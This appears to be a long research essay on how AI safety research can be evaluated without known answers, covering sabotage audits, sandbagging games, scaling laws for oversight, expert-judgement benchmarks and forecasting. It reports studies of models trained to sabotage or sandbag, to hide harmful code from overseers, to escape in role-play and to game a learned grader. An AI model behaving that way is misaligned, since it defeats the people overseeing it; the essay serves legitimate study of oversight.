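Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a short version of Anthropic's audit on models trained to sabotage the company's work. An AI investigator produced about 2,100 transcripts for each audit, and a human auditor classified all five models correctly within two hours. Random guessing would do this about 3% of the time. But the AI investigator's reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had found clear evidence against the other two but lost it when summarising thousands of conversations, so the human had to read the most suspicious transcripts. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, so this was a much easier test than the sandbagging game.

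Taylor and colleagues think that their planted flaws may be harder to find than accidental ones. The opposing team in their games trained the models to sandbag without reasoning about it, whereas a model that planned its deception might reveal the plan in its written reasoning. But such a model might also adapt to the investigators' methods, so it is unclear whether the games are too easy or too hard.

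The recorded answers in these games may also be less certain than they seem. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the ordinary model Qwen3-14B. Seven passed. The AuditBench developers had found that their training made the behaviours more common in all 56 of their main models, but they did not require a rate of one half. An investigator may therefore fail because the behaviour was too rare to notice.

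The designers have tried to make their games more realistic. Sheshadri and colleagues note that exploiting reward models is a known problem in commercial AI systems. They trained their model to exploit some biases, and it also exploited others that they had left out of the training, which suggests that it had learned a general objective instead of a list of habits. AuditBench recommends testing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which kind future models will resemble.

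Anthropic's AI investigators discovered unexpected behaviour in Claude 4 that nobody had planted. This is direct evidence that these investigators can find accidental flaws, but it doesn't show how often they miss them, because nobody has a complete list of Claude 4's flaws.

### Oversight at a chosen gap in ability

Researchers can also vary the difference in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this with four games in which one model tries to get away with something and a usually weaker one tries to stop it. They measured general ability by Elo rating, a system from chess, using ratings from a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The rating predicts that a player with rating *A* will beat one with rating *B* with probability

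1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. A model's skill at a particular game can differ from its general ability, so Engels and colleagues had many pairs of models play each game and calculated two more ratings for each model, one as overseer and one as opponent. They fitted lines showing how these ratings rise with general ability, and used the lines to estimate the overseer's chance of winning at any gap in general ability.

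| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As five villagers, identify and vote out one secret enemy | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

In Debate, the overseer adds almost nothing at this gap. The figure looks much better than the others, but a judge who guesses is right half the time.

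These estimates already allow the overseer to use intermediate models. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Each step is easier than overseeing the strongest model directly, but every step has to succeed. Suppose an overseer has an even chance against a model 400 points above it, and that skill in both roles rises by one point for every point of general ability. With two steps of 200 points, the overseer has a 76% chance at each step and a 58% chance (0.76²) of succeeding at both. With three steps, the chance is 82% at each but only 56% overall, so two steps are best in this example.

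The calculation treats the steps as independent, which they may not be. Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate and similar methods also have no good way to combine evidence whose errors are correlated.

These experiments can quickly measure how often an overseer succeeds at a particular game and gap, because software plays the games. Applying the results to superhuman systems requires assuming that the fitted lines continue beyond the models tested. The line for Backdoor Code might not continue. Stronger opponents won that game more often, but mostly because they were better at writing a harmful function that worked. Their working functions were no harder to detect than those of weaker opponents. Once every model can write a working harmful function, the advantage of greater ability might disappear, or models might start to get better at concealment.

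The games are also simpler than real oversight. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive the overseer because they couldn't retrain commercial models to do so. A model that plans an escape in a game might also be unable to carry it out in reality. In Wargames, stronger AIs were hardly any better at escaping than weaker ones, even after the researchers changed the rules to make ability matter more. The researchers regard the games as a first step and suggest applying the same method to more realistic tasks.

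Researchers could check the lines against new models. Before a developer releases its next model, they could use its predecessors' results to predict how often it will beat each overseer, then run the games once its general rating is available. If the predictions failed for a model only 100 points stronger than any in the original data, researchers would have little reason to trust them for a superhuman one.

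## Expert judgement where no outcome exists

Unlike a language model with a planted flaw, a research proposal that nobody has carried out has no known right answer. Funders and research managers still have to choose between such proposals all the time, and they usually ask experienced researchers. To turn these opinions into outcome labels, someone can record one researcher's preference as the answer and check how often other researchers share it. The label is then an expert's opinion of an idea, which is a proxy for how useful the idea would turn out to be.

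### How TASTE collects opinions

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark of this kind, built at Anthropic and published in August. A model reads two proposals for AI safety experiments and predicts which one an experienced researcher preferred.

The team started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, the nonprofit Redwood Research and AISI had written for a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and suggested questions that might have prompted it. One question was what research would help when a model does well on prompt-injection tests but new attacks still get through. The team dropped questions that were vague or gave away the original idea and added some of its own, for a total of 45.

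Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 proposals for each question. An AI grader cut these to 20, and an AI agent with human guidance chose the final three, partly by how closely they resembled the human-written ones. The team thought this made the proposals better but less original. This produced 135 proposals of about 280 words each. One would test whether an AI system can attack its monitor more successfully after observing side effects such as delays.

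Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals. Four of them read the three proposals for each question. They gave each proposal a score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. The four then split into two pairs, spent an hour discussing their disagreements over the 15 proposals, and revised their scores.

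### How often the researchers agreed

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

| Preferences | Agreement | Number compared |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 328 |
| All, after discussion | 49% | 285 |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 70 |
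| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 58 |
| Final benchmark | 77% | 85 |
| Final benchmark, where another researcher scored both proposals | 83% | 50 |

The initial 53% agreement is barely better than chance, and agreement rose after discussion only among researchers who were then very sure of their views. Even that rise, from 59% to 68%, could easily be chance because there were so few comparisons.

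An AI analysis of 129 recorded disagreements suggests why the experts differed. In 17% of cases, one expert had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct both. In another 21%, they gave different weight to importance, feasibility and novelty. The largest group, 23%, came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, which an experiment could settle but discussion can't.

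To build the benchmark, the team looked for pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. That researcher's preference became the label. The search found 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

Most of these pairs combine proposals for different questions, and often nobody in the opposing discussion pairs had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues therefore compared an outside researcher's score for each proposal, even when the two scores came from different people. This gave 77% agreement on 85 pairs, while the other seven produced only ties. The team thinks this figure is slightly too low, because one person may score more strictly than another. They also report a more usual measure,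 which uses only pairs where the same outside researcher scored both proposals. This measure gives the 83% figure, but it covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

The 77% agreement also depends on a few proposals and a few people. Without the four most common proposals, 52 pairs remain and agreement falls to about 70%. On 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the outside comparisons contradict the label. One researcher supplied about 40% of the labels, so a model that does well on TASTE may have learned a good deal about that person's taste.

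### How well models predict the preferences

Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The 19 models tested averaged 52%. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would typically score about 60% by luck. Fable 5 may still have done more than guess. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it improved by a similar amount when it had to score one proposal at a time.

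The instructions caused part of the difficulty. The human researchers had to judge each proposal on its merits rather than on how well it answered the question. The models had the same instructions but often failed to follow them when both proposals answered the same question. With the questions visible, Fable 5 was right on 69% of the pairs with different questions but only 31% of the 18 pairs that shared a question. When the team hid the question, its score on those 18 pairs rose to 47%.

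Models can also learn the wrong thing from expert labels. When the team showed models examples of past scores, the models often looked for individual reviewers' habits. One model reasoned that a particular reviewer mostly gave 3s and disliked projects that relied heavily on synthetic data. Learning such habits could raise a model's score on TASTE without making it a better judge of research.

### Why there are only 92 pairs

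Mule and colleagues made 11,488 pairs from leaderboards of published experimental results, about 125 times as many as TASTE has. TASTE's 135 proposals could form 9,045 pairs, but the benchmark includes only pairs for which the experts' preference passed a test of confidence and clarity. Such preferences were scarce and took time to collect. The scoring and discussion sessions took about 90 researcher-hours, or roughly an hour for each pair in the benchmark.

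More reviewers would produce more labels, but each label would still record an opinion and not the result of an experiment.

### Forecasting questions for Open Philanthropy

Forecasters also must decide how to handle questions that no experiment or official figure will settle. *AI safety forecasting questions*, published on 6 December 2023, is a long list of questions that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, commissioned to better understand future AI progress. David Mathers, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin did most of the early work, and Nuño Sempere completed the list. *Metaculus launches Future of AI series based on research* announced that Metaculus had turned some of the questions into live ones.

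Each question has one to three stars for importance, and most three-star questions also have tags. The tag FT marks a question that suits a forecasting tournament, in which people compete to make accurate predictions. UF marks a question that looks like a forecasting question but might be impossible or too difficult to resolve. Mathers and colleagues suggest paying a group of experienced forecasters to answer the UF questions anyway.

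| Section of the list | Suits a tournament (FT) | May be unresolvable (UF) | Three stars but neither tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of capabilities progress | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Safety and alignment | 8 | 11 | 1 |

The counts are only illustrative, because most questions have no tags and the writers call the boundary between FT and UF fairly arbitrary. By these counts, alignment questions are just slightly less resolvable than capabilities questions. One of the eight tournament questions about capabilities is when a classifier will reach 95% on RobustBench, which could equally count as a safety question. Moving it to the other section would erase the difference. The RobustBench question also shows that an FT tag does not guarantee an answer, since Bartoldson and colleagues expect robust accuracy to level off below 95%.

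The two sections differ more in the subjects of their tournament questions. Five of the eight alignment questions are about what people will think, for example whether at least 85% of alignment researchers will consider alignment solved by 2028. Three of these five are templates with blanks for the research programme and whoever will judge it. All eight capabilities questions are about quantities, such as the computation used in the largest training run or the number of cities with driverless taxis.

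### What a resolution council would decide

Many questions on the list resolve according to the best estimate of a "resolution council", a panel that would give its own judgement when there is no other source for the answer. Forecasters therefore have to predict both what will happen and how the council will judge it, though the second matters more for some questions than for others. The AI agents that Bosse and colleagues used to resolve questions instead look for facts that other people have reported.

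One of the capabilities questions concerns the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks, a public collection of datasets. For each dataset, C₁ is the computation needed to match the best result as of April 2023 using the methods of that time, and C₂ is the computation needed to get the same result at a later date. The number of halvings is log₂(C₁/C₂), so a fall from 800 units to 100 counts as log₂ 8 = 3 halvings. The answer is the council's estimate of the average number of halvings across all the datasets in 2025, 2030 or 2035.

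Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, points out that even a unit of computation is ambiguous, because some people count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and others count it as two. The ambiguity doesn't matter here if the council counts consistently, because doubling both C₁ and C₂ leaves their ratio unchanged. The council would have to fill gaps in the records, but anyone who doubted its estimate could rerun the programs and measure the computation.

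The alignment section has a tournament question on whether anyone will be able to systematically predict whether a large AI misbehaves, using interpretability alone, by 2025, 2030 or 2050. The model must have cost more than $10 million to train, in 2023 money. The council decides what counts as an interpretability method, but it would involve inspecting a model's neurons and activity instead of running the model to see what it does.

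This wording leaves several points open. Nearly every model misbehaves sometimes, so a method that always predicted misbehaviour would nearly always be right. It is unclear whether a linear probe would count if researchers had trained it on examples of the model misbehaving. A correct warning might also lead developers to prevent the behaviour that would confirm it. If a probe indicates that a model will sabotage its developer's research and the developer retrains the model, nobody will see the sabotage. The council would have to settle each of these points, and no measurement could show that it had settled them wrongly.

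Researchers could ask a narrower question, which is whether a team with access only to the internals of 40 models can predict how they behave in a fixed set of situations. Another team would test the models in those situations, and the predictions would have to be more accurate than a guess based on how often such models misbehave. This would leave the council much less to decide, though the situations might not include the kind of misbehaviour that matters most.

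### Forecasting later opinions and citations

Some questions resolve too late for anyone to use the answer, and Sempere gives the example of whether AI will permanently disempower humanity. Forecasters also have little incentive to predict that AI will bring unimaginable wealth if their prize arrives only after it has, because the prize will then be worth very little. Sempere mentions that one way around such problems is to have people predict what probability another group will give to the outcome in a year's time.

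Individual researchers can forecast their own later opinions by asking, "How will I rank the importance of this idea in three years?" One person who follows alignment research drafted a prediction market on whether a given approach would still seem important in four years, and planned to consult respected researchers before deciding. Such questions take little effort and resolve on schedule, as long as the person remembers to answer. The later opinion should be better informed, because there may be new results by then.

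However, a consistent forecaster cannot expect to change their mind in a particular direction. A researcher who gives an idea a 50% chance of being important, but expects to say 30% in three years, has a reason to say 30% now. Forecasts of a researcher's later opinion are therefore more useful when other people make them, because they may foresee a change of mind that the researcher doesn't. That later opinion is still only one person's, and someone who has spent three years on an idea may be reluctant to call it unimportant.

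Citation counts give a more objective answer. *PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) assembles about 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025. One task is to predict how many citations a paper will receive in its first 12 months from its title, abstract, authors and most important references. The papers received 5.6 citations on average. Resolving these questions doesn't require a panel, and each new batch of papers supplies thousands more.

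Ajith and colleagues describe citations as an imperfect proxy for scientific impact and a measure of early attention. A paper with a striking but mistaken result can collect many citations, including some from the people who refute it. A twelve-month citation count can also end before a claim is tested, as it would have for half of the claims about sparse autoencoders and their measures discussed earlier.

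### Training on a limited number of expert reviews

Experts can't review every answer a model produces during training. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (May 2026), Ye and Benton studied how well a model can be trained with a limited number of reviews. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write 1,000-word plans for the first experiment in an alignment project, using about 300 real project proposals. Claude Opus 4.5 stood in for the human expert, scoring plans and writing reviews of them. A second copy of Haiku graded the plans during training, and its scores served as the reward, so Opus had to review only a fraction of the plans.

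Training against this grader improved the plans at first. Within a few hundred steps, the scores Opus gave them began to fall, because Haiku was learning to write plans that scored well with the grader but not with Opus. The start of the decline varied from run to run. Ye and Benton therefore paused training to collect new reviews from Opus, updated the grader and continued.

The method of updating the grader made a large difference. Training directly on Opus's scores gave an improvement of 18 points, which the researchers treated as the full gap. Training with an unimproved grader recovered 39% of this gap if they stopped in time. Adding written guidance to the grader's prompt did not help, recovering about 35%. Training the grader on Opus's full reviews recovered the whole gap with about a tenth as many reviews as direct training. In a parallel experiment on short stories, a grader that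 learned only from numerical scores stopped tracking the expert within 200 steps of every update, while graders that learned from written reviews were more reliable.

Even a tenth is a lot of reviewing. Of the two successful runs on alignment plans, the one that used fewer reviews began with 3,000 and added 1,500 every 250 steps. At TASTE's pace of six minutes per proposal, human experts would need 300 hours for the first 3,000, and these plans are more than three times as long as TASTE's proposals.

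Opus 4.5 is also a doubtful substitute for a human expert. It scored 54% on TASTE, which is close to chance, although judging proposals is not quite the same task as judging experiment plans. Haiku may therefore have learned to meet standards that differ from those of human researchers. Ye and Benton could check whether the grader still matched Opus by asking Opus for more reviews, but they had no similar way to check whether Opus was right.

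### Agreement and correctness

Experts can agree and still be wrong. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability *a*. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

We would see 77% agreement if *a* were about 0.87. We would see the same agreement if *a* were 0.13, because experts who are usually wrong in the same direction also agree. If the experts share a mistaken theory, their errors are not independent, and this calculation no longer applies. Bowkis and colleagues expect such systematic errors in human judgements of AI safety.

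The record of expert judgement is not encouraging even where outcomes exist. Wen and colleagues recruited researchers to pick the better of two methods, and the researchers' majority vote was no better than chance. Selecting experts by their forecasting record might help, but Sempere describes how a good record can mislead. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, it takes 50 years on average to occur. Until it does, a forecaster who always says 0% will have a better score than one who correctly says 2%.

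Defenders of expert review can reply that removing bad proposals is useful even if reviewers can't identify the best one. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals are worth carrying out and reviewers judge each one correctly 77% of the time. They would keep about 15 of the good proposals and 18 of the bad ones, raising the share of good proposals from 20% to 46%. With 60% accuracy, the share would still rise to 27%.

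This reply is most convincing for obvious faults, such as repeating published work or choosing an experiment that can't answer the question. The methods that Wen and colleagues used had all appeared in conference papers, so experts might do better on a mixture that includes plainly bad ideas. In TASTE, agreement on proposals for the same question rose from 68% to 83% when the label came from scores at least two points apart, though on only 18 comparisons. For proposals of similar quality, the researchers' agreement was close to chance, so filtering by their opinions would be close to random selection.

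A filter also discards some good ideas. In the example with 77% accuracy, reviewers reject about five of the 20 good proposals. This loss may be acceptable if their mistakes are random. But if they share a blind spot, they will keep rejecting the same kind of idea, and nobody will discover the mistake because nobody will carry out the work.

A funder could check reviewers' judgement by carrying out some of the proposals they rejected. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in the first selection round for the fellowship, without revealing who had written them. One ranked last and the other 37th out of 74. Only attempting the projects could show whether those rankings were fair. The fellowship gives each project two people for four months and up to $15,000 a month for computing. Carrying out all 50 proposals in TASTE on these terms would take 400 person-months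 and up to $3 million for computing, and someone would still have to judge which results mattered more.

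## Whether skill learned on answerable questions carries over

Developers can't train an AI system directly on questions that have no recorded answer, and expert opinion is a doubtful substitute. They could instead train it on alignment questions that do get answered and hope that it also gets better at judging the unanswered ones. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to predict the results of alignment experiments and might then predict whether a new AI system will scheme in real use.

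To predict the results of many different experiments, a model may have to learn what causes AI systems to behave as they do, and that knowledge would help with other questions too. Prediction is also part of choosing what to study. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it, and can save the compute for experiments whose results are uncertain.

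### Training proxies and true tasks

Bowkis and colleagues call the easily scored task the training proxy and the task that developers care about the true task. In their main example, the training proxy is predicting the outcomes of existing honesty evaluations, and the true task is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly. Both seem to require understanding what drives a model's behaviour.

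Three claims have to be true for this training to work:

1. Performance on the proxy reliably indicates performance on the true task. A model that predicts honesty evaluations better must also design better honesty experiments.
2. This link survives the move from training to real use. It could break if, for example, the models under study learn to recognise honesty evaluations.
3. The skill itself survives the move. A system that can predict the behaviour of today's models must also be able to predict the behaviour of later ones.

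Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the last two, because developers can keep training a system on new data while people use it. That helps only if the new data includes reliable answers. The first claim is hard to check, because nobody can measure transfer to a task without a way to score it.

They also warn that the training proxy is "no better than your alignment evaluations". Suppose an honesty evaluation gives the right verdict on 70% of models. A system that correctly predicts 90% of those verdicts, with errors unrelated to the evaluation's own, is right about honesty 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the time. Predicting every verdict correctly would raise this only to 70%, whereas making the evaluation 90% accurate instead would raise it to 82%.

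Models already do well at tasks without clear answers, such as writing, even though much of their training uses tasks that software can check. Their success at writing is weak evidence that skill will transfer to tasks that people judge badly because, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, people are good at judging writing, so developers can train on those judgements directly.

### Forecasting misalignment from training data

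*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing attempt to train on resolved alignment questions. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, can have unexpected side effects. For example, a narrow flaw in the data sometimes makes a model misbehave in many other situations. Each question in the paper asks whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will clearly increase a particular failure, such as deception. The study used 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures, and obtained more than 5,000 answers.

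To measure a failure, they gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer. In one question, a user plans to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned answer praises the plan.

In their forecaster, an AI agent reads the dataset and writes a report, which a language model uses to rate how strongly the data pushes a model towards the failure in question and towards misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical formula combines these ratings with how often the failure appeared in other training runs and how often the model showed it beforehand. The researchers fitted the formula to results from 12 weaker models and tested it on 426 questions involving five stronger models and new datasets.

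Given one case where the failure increased and one where it did not, the forecaster gave the first a higher probability 80% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. The best of the leading language models scored 65% without special training, and an open model fine-tuned on the questions scored 68%. The forecaster's Brier score was 0.134. The answer was yes for about 22% of the test questions, so a constant forecast of 22% would have had a Brier score of about 0.17.

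The skill therefore carried over to stronger models and new data. But those models, such as GPT-4.1, were well behind the best ones of 2026, and the forecaster can answer only one kind of question. It can't evaluate a plan for overseeing a superhuman system, because such a plan has no fine-tuning dataset for the forecaster to use.

Chen, Lee and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove harmful examples from a set of chatbot conversations, then fine-tuned four models on the rest. In the multiple-choice test, this filter gave the best result for three models and tied for best on the fourth. They then used Petri, the tool Anthropic's researchers had used to check their alignment methods, to audit GPT-4.1 in open-ended conversations. Fine-tuning worsened the audit rating by 0.09 with the filter and by 0.13 without it, a difference within the margin of error. The filter may have a small benefit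 that the audit could not detect. But Chen, Lee and colleagues suggest that the forecaster may have learned to predict multiple-choice answers that are a poor guide to open-ended behaviour, the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe.

### Transfer in other kinds of research

In capabilities research, Wang, Liu and colleagues improved predictions by using records from other experimental setups, but the models that Mule and colleagues trained did much worse outside language processing.

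Transfer looks stronger when the answer is a paper's popularity. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to pick the more cited paper in each of 720,341 pairs matched by field and period. On 904 pairs from the year after the training data ended, the accuracy of the larger of their two main models rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. The skill also carried over to fields left out of the training and to other measures of how well researchers received a paper. However, a model can predict citations by learning which topics attract attention, without considering whether a paper's claims are true. In one correct prediction, the model reasoned that a general training algorithm would stay relevant longer than a method for making training data.

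Other attempts found larger losses. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), models trained on management research lost at least 17 percentage points on average when they judged work from seven other fields. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), fine-tuning improved predictions of people's answers within the same studies by 71% when the experimental conditions were new, and by 49% when the outcome was new. Moving from the results of honesty tests to honesty in real use changes both the outcome and the conditions, so it may be the harder kind of transfer.

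### Knowing which predictions to trust

Even a mediocre forecaster is useful if it can tell which of its predictions are reliable. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this, using 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. The 15 models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts got about 20%. The scores are low partly because 60% of the questions asked for a number or an explanation and were not multiple choice.

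The experts and models also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. A laboratory could therefore rely on the experts' predictions for the questions they rated most feasible and run experiments for the rest, but it could not use the models' ratings to do this. At most about a fifth of the experts' predictions can have been in the most feasible group, though, because their overall accuracy was 20%.

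The models that Sehwag and colleagues tested did better on questions that the experts considered feasible, so a team could use expert ratings to decide which of a model's predictions to trust. Training may also help. None of these models were trained for the task, and the newest, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are about a year old. The forecaster that Chen, Lee and colleagues fitted to past results had a calibration error of 0.05, compared with 0.11–0.12 for leading models without such training.

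### Training on what researchers did next

Bowkis and colleagues' true task is to design an experiment, which is harder to score than a prediction. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, scored proposals by comparing them with later papers. They gave a model a research question and up to five earlier papers, and the model wrote a proposal. A search program found the ten most similar papers from the following year, another language model rated how well the proposal matched each one, and the highest rating became the score.

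The researchers made their training examples from 2024 conference papers and tested the models on 2025 papers. Training raised the score of the largest, 14-billion-parameter model from 63.0 to 69.7. Experts compared 60 of its proposals with ones derived from published papers on the same questions. They preferred the model's proposal 25 times and the human-derived one 25 times, with ten ties. A coding agent carried out two of the model's proposals with a little human help, and one of them improved accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by about 4%.

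The plans for experiments improved much less than the ideas:

| Model | Hypothesis before | Hypothesis after | Experimental details before | Experimental details after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.5 | 68.1 | 55.0 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.3 | 68.7 | 54.8 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 65.8 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 56.7 |

This is discouraging for alignment, where finding a good experiment is often the hardest part. Wang, Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that their score favours mainstream or incremental work, because an original idea that nobody pursued has no later paper to match. If alignment researchers are neglecting an important danger, a model trained this way would learn to neglect it too.

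### Learning to prefer projects with quick scores

A system that chooses its own projects may also learn to avoid those that nobody can score. For example, it might choose to improve the score on a jailbreak benchmark rather than find out why an alignment method stops working in unfamiliar situations.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 60% | 20% |
| Value of a success | 1 | 10 |
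| Expected value | 0.6 | 2 |
| Reward for a success | 1 | 0, because nobody can score it in time |

Suppose the system makes ten attempts, five at each project, and three of the attempts at A succeed. The average reward is 0.3. Training weights each attempt by its reward minus this average. The weights total 3 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = +1.5 for A and 5 × (−0.3) = −1.5 for B, so the system becomes more likely to choose A. If this continues until it always chooses A, its average reward doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, while the average value of its work falls from 1.3 to 0.6.

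Developers could prevent this by leaving the attempts at B out of the calculation. The average reward for A alone is 0.6, so the total for A becomes 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 = 0, and the preference for A stops growing. Developers could also choose the projects themselves. Either way, the system would still learn nothing from its attempts at B. Developers could have experts score B, but then the system would also learn from the scores the experts got wrong.

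Real systems seem to favour questions with clear scores. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave groups of agents the main questions of three recent conference papers and withheld the findings. One paper explains how a type of neural network represents and forgets information over time. The agents often tried to improve the network's memory instead of explaining it, which gave them a number to aim for. They recovered 42% of that paper's findings, compared with 70% and 76% for the other two. An author of one of the papers rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond its findings and gave three quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they focused on minor details.

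Du and Chung did not test whether training on scored tasks caused this preference. The agents may also have chosen easier questions because they couldn't answer the harder ones. But two measures can weaken the preference. In the main experiments, a supervising agent made the others stick to their plans for a minimum time, and the agents regularly received prompts to reconsider whether their work mattered. Without these measures, the share of findings they recovered for one paper fell from 76% to 58%.

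Instructions can have a large effect too. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports that changing one sentence shifted the same model's questions from computer caches and document retrieval to social problems. Even so, the paper describes choosing a question whose answer matters as the weakest point of its system. The training task can also exclude slow projects. Ye and Benton asked their model for experiments that one researcher could finish in about a week, so it got no practice at planning anything longer.

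People who use AI may face similar pressure. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers and found that the use of AI tools is associated with more influence for individual scientists but a narrower range of topics. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that the range narrows partly because AI methods need numbers to optimise, which draws researchers towards problems they can quantify.

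### A test with slow questions held back

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing training proxies on research problems that people solved after a model's knowledge cutoff. For alignment, researchers could do this in four steps:

1. Choose an open model with an early knowledge cutoff, so that more results are new to it.
2. Collect disputes that researchers settled after the cutoff and at least six months after the original claim. Write each question from the original claim alone, so that the wording doesn't hint at the answer.
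3. Train one copy of the model on alignment questions that resolved within days, leaving out anything that bears on the disputes. Train a second copy on capabilities questions, and leave a third untrained.
4. Have all three copies answer the questions about the disputes without access to the web.

If only the first copy improves, it has probably learned something about alignment that carries over. If the first two improve equally, general practice at prediction may be enough.

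Suppose half of the answers are yes, so guessing is right 50% of the time, and the trained model's true accuracy is 60%. Researchers want at most a 5% chance of mistaking a guesser for a model that differs from chance, and an 80% chance of detecting the real skill (called 80% power). The number of disputes they need is approximately

*n* = [1.96 √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 √(0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

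| True accuracy | Disputes needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 200 |
| 70% | about 50 |
| 80% | about 20 |

The test needs more disputes if some of them are related. If they came in groups of five about the same method, and a model's successes within a group had a correlation of 0.3, the test would need about 430 disputes instead of 194. Comparing a trained copy of the model with an untrained one takes slightly more disputes than testing one copy against chance. If training changed 20% of the answers from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong, researchers would need about 230 independent disputes to detect the improvement.

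Alignment research probably doesn't have 200 suitable claims readily available. The eight claims about sparse autoencoders and their measures would be suitable, but a model with 60% accuracy would have to get all eight right to do significantly better than chance, which would happen less than 2% of the time. A model could also reach 62.5% accuracy by always predicting failure, because five of the eight claims failed. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a plan for a team to repeat published experiments, says that nobody had yet systematically tried to verify empirical AI safety papers.

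Someone would therefore have to search the literature and write the questions. *SciPredict* took experts 7,380 hours and cost $336,000, or about 18 hours and $830 per question. At that rate, 200 alignment questions would take about 3,600 hours and cost $166,000, which is affordable, provided there are enough settled disputes to write them from.

Some disputes that seem settled may reopen. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait, such as a liking for cats, by training on number sequences written by another model that has it. Du and Chung's agents found that this worked best when the trainable add-on they attached to the model was of intermediate size. Their result agreed with a June 2026 paper by Nief and colleagues, which called subliminal learning an artefact of such add-ons. But in July, Lawrence Feng argued that it happens with add-ons of every size, given enough data and the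 right learning rate, so an answer recorded in June might have needed changing a month later.

Capabilities research could provide an easier first test, because it has more slow questions with known answers. If training on fast capabilities questions didn't help with slow ones, there would be less reason to expect such training to help in alignment. A success in alignment would be better evidence, but it would still cover only questions that researchers had settled within a few years. The skill might not extend to questions they can't settle at all.

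### Producing more answers

The easiest way to get more resolved questions is to record predictions before experiments that researchers already plan to run. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), researchers and ten AI models predicted the results of six AI safety experiments and were often wrong. If ten teams each recorded predictions for 50 experiments over a year, they would have 500 resolved questions. Most would be questions that resolve quickly, so they would be more useful for training than for testing whether the skill carries over.

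Replications can settle slower disputes. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* describes a plan to hire people to replicate papers, starting with a summer pilot. It also considers offering bounties to outsiders, but even a minimal replication could need thousands of dollars of computing. It proposes choosing papers by their influence, how much other research depends on them, how likely they seem to fail to replicate, cost, and recency. The aim was to finish some replications within weeks of a paper's publication.

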